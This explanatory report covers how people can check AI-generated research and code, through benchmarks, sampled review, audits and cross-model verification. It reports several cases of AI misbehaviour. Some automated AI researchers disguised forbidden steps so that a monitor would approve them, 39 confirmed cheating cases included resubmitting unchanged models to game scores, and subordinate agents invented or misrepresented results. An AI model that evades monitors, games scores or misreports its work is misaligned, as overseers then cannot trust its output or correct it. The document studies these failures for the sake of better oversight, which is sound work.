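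Rerunning the agents' experiments would not have exposed the main faults. The agents supplied code for reproducing every result, but the authors objected to the choice of data and the conclusions. Many AI research systems can't even be rerun exactly. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run.

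Two papers are too few to show how well agents do research in general, and newer models have since appeared. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. More fundamentally, this kind of grading requires someone who has already worked on the question, so it can measure how good an agent is, but a laboratory can't use it routinely on questions that nobody else has studied.

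### Research graded by benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, instead chose problems for which other people had already built tests. They picked ten ways in which language models misbehave, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five AI researchers running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and use the scores to choose what to try next.

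The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, while one that closes half the gap on all three scores 0.5.

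Chen and colleagues guarded against methods that raised the score without improving the model. They didn't tell the AI researchers about one additional benchmark, and they failed any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. Each AI researcher also had to describe its method before seeing the result, and a monitor compared the description with the code. On the hidden benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The best methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further test.

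They also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score.

The outputs could be checked because somebody had decided beforehand what would count as deception or a harmful answer. Without a benchmark for a failure, the AI researchers would have had no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of AI safety research lack such benchmarks. It warns that automated work could look convincing but contain errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe.

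### When the test is wrong

Benchmarks have faults too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real projects and uses automated tests to check whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

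That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A programmer who solved all 500 correctly might therefore score only 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution may reproduce incidental details that an overly strict test requires, and so score higher than a model that solves the problem correctly but differently. In another audit that year, OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

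An audit of problems that models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict. Tests that accept wrong solutions are harder to notice, because programmers have more reason to examine a test that rejects their correct solution than one that accepts their faulty one. Lax tests are also more dangerous for an overseer deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

### What a clean sample shows

When nobody can read every change, a reviewer can read a random sample, as with the lines of a long proof. If 1 per cent of changes were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones only about one time in twenty. A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 changes can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, if she finds no faults, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of changes she read.

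This result barely depends on the total number of changes, which makes sampling attractive when output grows quickly. But He's study covered 196,212 pull requests, and if 1 per cent of those were faulty, there would be nearly 2,000 faulty changes.

The calculation also fails in three common situations:

- *The sample is not random.* If reviewers pick short changes because they are easier to read, they learn about short changes. The 59.4 per cent in OpenAI's audit likewise doesn't apply to the problems it left out.
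- *The reviewer cannot recognise a fault.* If she notices only half of the faults she reads, a clean sample of 300 puts the fault rate below 2 per cent instead of 1. If she notices one in ten, the bound is 10 per cent. Using AI may make this problem worse. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code.
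- *The producer adapts to the review.* Some of Chen's AI researchers disguised forbidden steps in their proposals so that the monitor would approve them. A reviewer who always looks for the same signs may end up with a sample in which those signs are missing and the faults remain.

Bodkin and colleagues want to use sampling to test whether people understand the work they approve. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, meaning that a person supervises and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do both without understanding the output. They analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen.

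Under one proposal, independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral candidate. They would give too little notice for anyone to catch up on the work, and nobody could use AI to answer. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. A 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure would require 17 random audits if a quarter of all projects would fail, and 90 if only one in twenty would.

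These audits would make it harder to approve work without reading it, but understanding a piece of work doesn't make it correct. A team could also fluently repeat an explanation from the AI system that wrote the code, including any mistakes, and the auditors would need to know the subject well enough to notice them.

### When models judge better than they write

The obvious way to review more AI output is to have another AI system do it. This is promising where models are better at checking answers than producing them, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three forms of this gap in *The Future of Facts*. The gap is computational when a problem is hard to solve but its solution is easy to check, as with factoring. It is aesthetic when someone can recognise good writing but not produce it, and factual when a model can confirm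 that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital.

To study the gap between recognising a fact and supplying it, researchers trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. When they were trained further on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. With enough training on a fact, the gap usually closed. Two commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. They did well at both tasks for widely reported stock prices, but for some more obscure facts they could only recognise the answer, and for the least-covered facts they could do neither.

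Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to check them. As a checker, such a model would approve outdated information that it would no longer write itself. It could also approve code that uses an old version of a library, although the experiment didn't test this.

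The evidence is less clear for research. Kirgis's agents asked an AI reviewer to grade their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, so they seemed better at finding the problems than at fixing them. But since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Another automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

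### A second opinion from another model

When a model is confident but wrong, asking it how sure it is won't reveal the error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests whether a second model can detect such errors. In one example, a Llama model wrongly states, with high confidence, that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model, from a different family, assigns "1942" a low probability when it processes the answer, and the method treats that low probability as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

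The signal can be measured by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer surprises the second model more than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would give 50 per cent. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise was higher for the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 59 per cent for the first model's own uncertainty. The checker didn't have to be larger than the model it checked. When a Qwen model checked an OLMo model of about the same size, the figure was 90 per cent.

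A model from a different family wasn't always a better checker, though. When a small Llama model answered trivia questions from memory, a larger Llama model picked out the wrong answer 94 per cent of the time and a Qwen model only 74 per cent. The larger Llama model also knew more of the answers, so knowledge may have mattered more than independence. All of these models were small by current standards.

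The experiment shows that a second model can detect some of the first model's mistakes, but not how often the two make the same ones. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so using the best model from each company does not ensure independent checks.

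Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. They make an economic argument rather than measuring the effect, and checks by the same model can still be useful. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge caught all five.

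Chen and colleagues relied heavily on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, to propose the methods, approve the code, and make the final decision about suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a trick the model judges acceptable when doing research may also pass when it is monitoring.

### Why the highest score is partly a mistake

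Even a checker that is right on average can mislead someone who uses it to choose the best of many solutions. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and an imperfect checker scores them, the solution with the highest score is probably better than average, but the checker has probably also overrated it.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for a simple case. Let *G* be a solution's true quality and *E* the checker's error, both measured in standard deviations from their averages and independent of each other. The score is

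*P* = *ρG* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *E*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the true quality. If both follow the bell curve, the highest of 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect checker (*ρ* = 1), the winner's quality would be 2.5 above the mean too. With *ρ* = 0.5, its expected quality is only 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25, while the expected error in its favour is 0.87 × 2.5, or about 2.2. Three-quarters of the winner's lead in the scores is then due to error.

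In this model, choosing from more solutions still improves the result, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. In practice the result can be worse, because a wider search may find solutions that happen to exploit a particular weakness in the checker. Reddy and Karmakar tested this with short programs made from six operations, such as doubling and squaring. They measured a program's true quality as the share of eight examples on which it gave the right output. One checker ran the programs, while the other looked only at which operations they contained and which were next to each other.

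When the first checker picked the best of 2,048 programs, the average quality was 0.83, compared with 0.08 for a program chosen at random. With the second checker, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the scores kept rising. In a larger version of the test, quality levelled off instead of falling. The experiments were deliberately small, but Reddy and Karmakar also found that a weak AI judge became less reliable when it picked the best of many programs written by a real language model.

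This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the checker. When Reddy and Karmakar told a language model to write solutions that would fool the judge, its scores did not rise. But selecting the ordinary attempts that the judge scored highest produced large gaps between those scores and the results of real tests. An honest system can therefore submit misleading work if its developer keeps only what the checker scores highest. Training has a similar effect because it reinforces whatever scored well.

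Chance variation in the scores can cause some of this. Chen's AI researchers produced roughly 150 scored methods for each comparison with human ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their top scores are biased upwards for this reason. Of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 26 involved exploiting the same effect by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which one AI researcher described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

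The remedy is to evaluate the winner on a test that wasn't used to choose it. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they relied on the simulated conversations for the final test. A software company that merges whichever AI-written fix its automated reviewer rates highest also needs a second test, and approval by someone who hasn't read the fix doesn't count as one.
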